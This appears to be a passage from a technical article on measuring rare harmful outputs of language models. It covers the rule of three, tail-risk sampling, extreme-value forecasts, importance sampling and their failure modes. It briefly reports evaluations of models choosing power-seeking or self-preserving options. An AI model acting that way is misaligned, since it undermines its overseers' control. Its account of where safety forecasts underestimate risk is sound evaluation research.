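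Filtering can also leave gaps, because claims in a text depend on each other. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one wrong. The filter removed the mistake and the final answer, so the user received a correct but unfinished calculation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that a language model can introduce new false claims when it repairs the filtered text. It proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers, so that whole responses come from a region of high confidence and need no filtering.

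For a Colombian high jumper in the biography test, the filter deleted every claim, and GPT-4 recommended a search engine instead. This is better than a false biography, but it counts as a success under the guarantee even though the user still has no answer.

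## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures, such as helping somebody make a weapon, matter even if they occur in only one conversation in a million. A test of a few thousand prompts will usually contain none of them. The tester can still estimate how common these failures could be and yet not appear in the test, and can look for prompts on which the model came close to failing.

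### No failures in n tests

Suppose a model answers n independent prompts without a failure. If its failure rate is R, the chance of this clean result is (1 − R)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of R at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − R) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

R ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(1 − R) ≈ −R, which is accurate when R is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) credits it to papers from 1981 and 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. For 30 operations, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

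A million conversations without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million. A billion further conversations could still contain about 3,000 failures, or none, because the rule only limits the rate from above. The tester would need three billion conversations without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

The 3/n bound assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. A test with 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has a million answers, but if some prompts fail every time, the test can only bound the share of such prompts at 3 in 1,000.

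Finally, the later prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the prompts that cause failures are ten times as common among users as they were in the test, the billion conversations could contain 30,000 failures instead of 3,000. Replaying real conversations before a release makes the match more plausible, but its estimates also become less precise when failures are very rare.

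### Measuring how close a prompt came to failing

Recording one pass or fail per prompt hides large differences in risk. Here q(x) is the chance that the model fails in the way in question on prompt x. The model will usually pass on a prompt with q(x) = 0.01, and also on one with q(x) = 0.000000001. But if users send the first prompt 1,000 times, the model will fail about ten times.

A tester can estimate q(x) by sampling many answers to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 313 harmful requests, none of which used a trick to get around the model's safety training.

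| Requests with at least one harmful answer | One answer, temperature zero | 10,000 answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B look about equally safe. After 10,000 answers per request, Qwen had failed on more than twice as many requests as Phi-4. Some of these failures may be grading mistakes, since a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers.

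If the tester can write down a failing answer in advance, they can compute its probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling. This works even if the probability is one in a billion. It counts only one wording, so it underestimates q(x) when the model could express the same content in other ways.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures among far more prompts than the tester can try. The work comes mainly from Anthropic. The method has four steps:

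1. Measure q(x) for each of m test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q(x)).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all prompts that would score higher as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve the line for ψ, and convert back with q = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

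The score spreads out small probabilities. A q(x) of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. Any score converts back to a number between 0 and 1, so the forecast can't exceed 100%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel, has an upper tail that falls off exponentially, which makes log S a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, by analogy with how regularly a model's training loss falls as training grows. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

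Suppose a tester measures 999 prompts and the ten highest values of q(x) are 1.13%, 0.55%, 0.34%, 0.23%, 0.17%, 0.13%, 0.11%, 0.09%, 0.07% and 0.06% (invented figures). One answer to each of these ten prompts would show no failure 97% of the time. The ten scores lie on the line

log₁₀ S = −6 − 2ψ

so the riskiest of n prompts should have a score of about (log₁₀ n − 6)/2.

| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Its q(x) |
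|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about the size of the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen risk. Here, about one prompt in 5.4 million would fail more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also combine the forecast tail with the measured values to estimate the chance of at least one failure in n prompts, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − q(x)) over those prompts. That chance can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. For example, a million prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing would produce ten failures on average.

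### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test by Jones and colleagues looked at whether models gave dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They repeatedly drew a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts from the same pool was to produce that sentence.

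For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten, and calculated the highest score it would produce. They call this the log-normal method. It assumes that typical prompts show how risky the most extreme ones will be. The table gives the average error of both methods in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
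|---|---|---|
| q(x) of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The ten-score forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may release a model based on them.

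If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% of ten-score forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The absolute errors were small, below 0.02 on average, because even the riskiest prompts seldom produced that exact sentence. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error for 10,000 later prompts from 2.2 powers of ten to 1.3.

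In a smaller experiment that came closer to how users encounter failures, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key piece of information in any wording. The forecast's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the riskiest later prompt would be no worse than the riskiest test prompt. In cases where no test prompt failed half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 100 answers, so forecasting from sampled answers works only when the riskiest test prompts already fail fairly often.

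The method also worked in a test without hostile users. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each led a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. The method's average error on individual questions was 0.06 powers of ten, half that of the log-normal method. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

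### Why ten points make the forecast fragile

The highest score in a sample depends heavily on luck and strongly affects the slope of the line. If the riskiest test prompt in the invented example had a q(x) of 3% instead of 1.13%, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 19% to 41%. With a q(x) of 0.6%, it would fall to 13%. Neither q(x) would be unusual. In samples of 999 prompts from this tail, the highest q(x) is at least 3% about 28% of the time and at most 0.6% about 16% of the time.

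Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguish this kind of noise from two other sources of error. With ten points, noise makes the forecast too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues underestimating the risk only 34% of the time. A second error arises if the tail is curved, because the line then continues in the wrong direction. Using more points reduces the noise but can increase the error from curvature, because the line must also fit less extreme prompts.

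The third error arises when the test misses a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. If such prompts make up one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 later prompts will almost certainly include some. If the test contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. No method of fitting the line can correct this if ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare kind.

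Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts too. They took WildChat conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

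These errors can occur even if the test and later prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. They did not test changes in the distribution, but they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts and users may try a model in new settings. A forecast of the highest q(x) is very sensitive to such changes. Suppose two in every billion user prompts belong to a new kind on which the model always fails. The total variation distance from the old mix is at most two billionths, so the average failure rate hardly changes. But a billion prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one of the new kind, which would raise the highest q(x) to 1. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a general version of this result for two other common measures of distance.

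Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and trained the model to make the forecast from the test set match the result on the deployment set. In a game where a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. A version that barely changed the model improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts. Training against a risk score can make the score less informative, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

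### Making rare failures more frequent

Another approach is to cause failures on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues use it to measure q(x) with fewer samples. They add a vector to a model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

q(x) = average of h(y) × p(y given x) / s(y given x)

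Here p is the original model's probability for answer y, s is the altered model's, and h(y) is 1 if the grader labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. Then q(x) is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 250 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

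In experiments, Angell and colleagues' method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for hallucinations, on 20 questions designed to provoke them. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

The estimates also showed that the chance of a rare failure can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. They then used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the prompts at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result therefore shows that the forecast transfers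 to new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it transfers to new requests.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied rare prompts instead of rare answers. Their models ran at temperature zero, so each prompt either produced a given token or did not. They tested methods for estimating the share of random prompts that would produce the token, using tokens whose true share was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true shares by running three very small models on about 4.3 billion prompts for each of eight prompt distributions. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

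Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token and weights them by how common they are in the original distribution. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such prompts. Its better version records the model's internal state on many random prompts, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different prompts into billions of artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation because finding a prompt that triggers the failure may sometimes be impossible.

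A later retest on the same benchmark made the ranking less clear. Importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of zero, for which the original accuracy measure is undefined. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the estimates without that adjustment. They confirmed that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens and found that activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities.

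The best method then depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, so it favors methods that overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method moves through the model's internal states in stages, each closer to producing the token. It was usually more accurate when both kinds of error were penalized about equally, but activation extrapolation was better when underestimates were penalized much more. All these results concern single tokens from tiny models on artificial prompts, which are very different from harmful advice in a real conversation.

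Two other studies from 2026 apply similar ideas to larger models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that learns which inputs are likely to cause errors and samples those more often. The program estimates error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. At an error rate of 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million prompts for the same precision.

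*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive output. The method needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and searches for similar prompts with even worse results. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass that stage's threshold, the estimated probability after four stages is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The method can reach such estimates with as few as 200 prompts.

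To calculate these probabilities, Eshra and colleagues needed a prompt distribution they could write down exactly. They built one by using a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. Changing the second model changes the prompts, and the estimated probabilities vary substantially as a result. Eshra and colleagues therefore use these probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often real users will encounter the behaviour.
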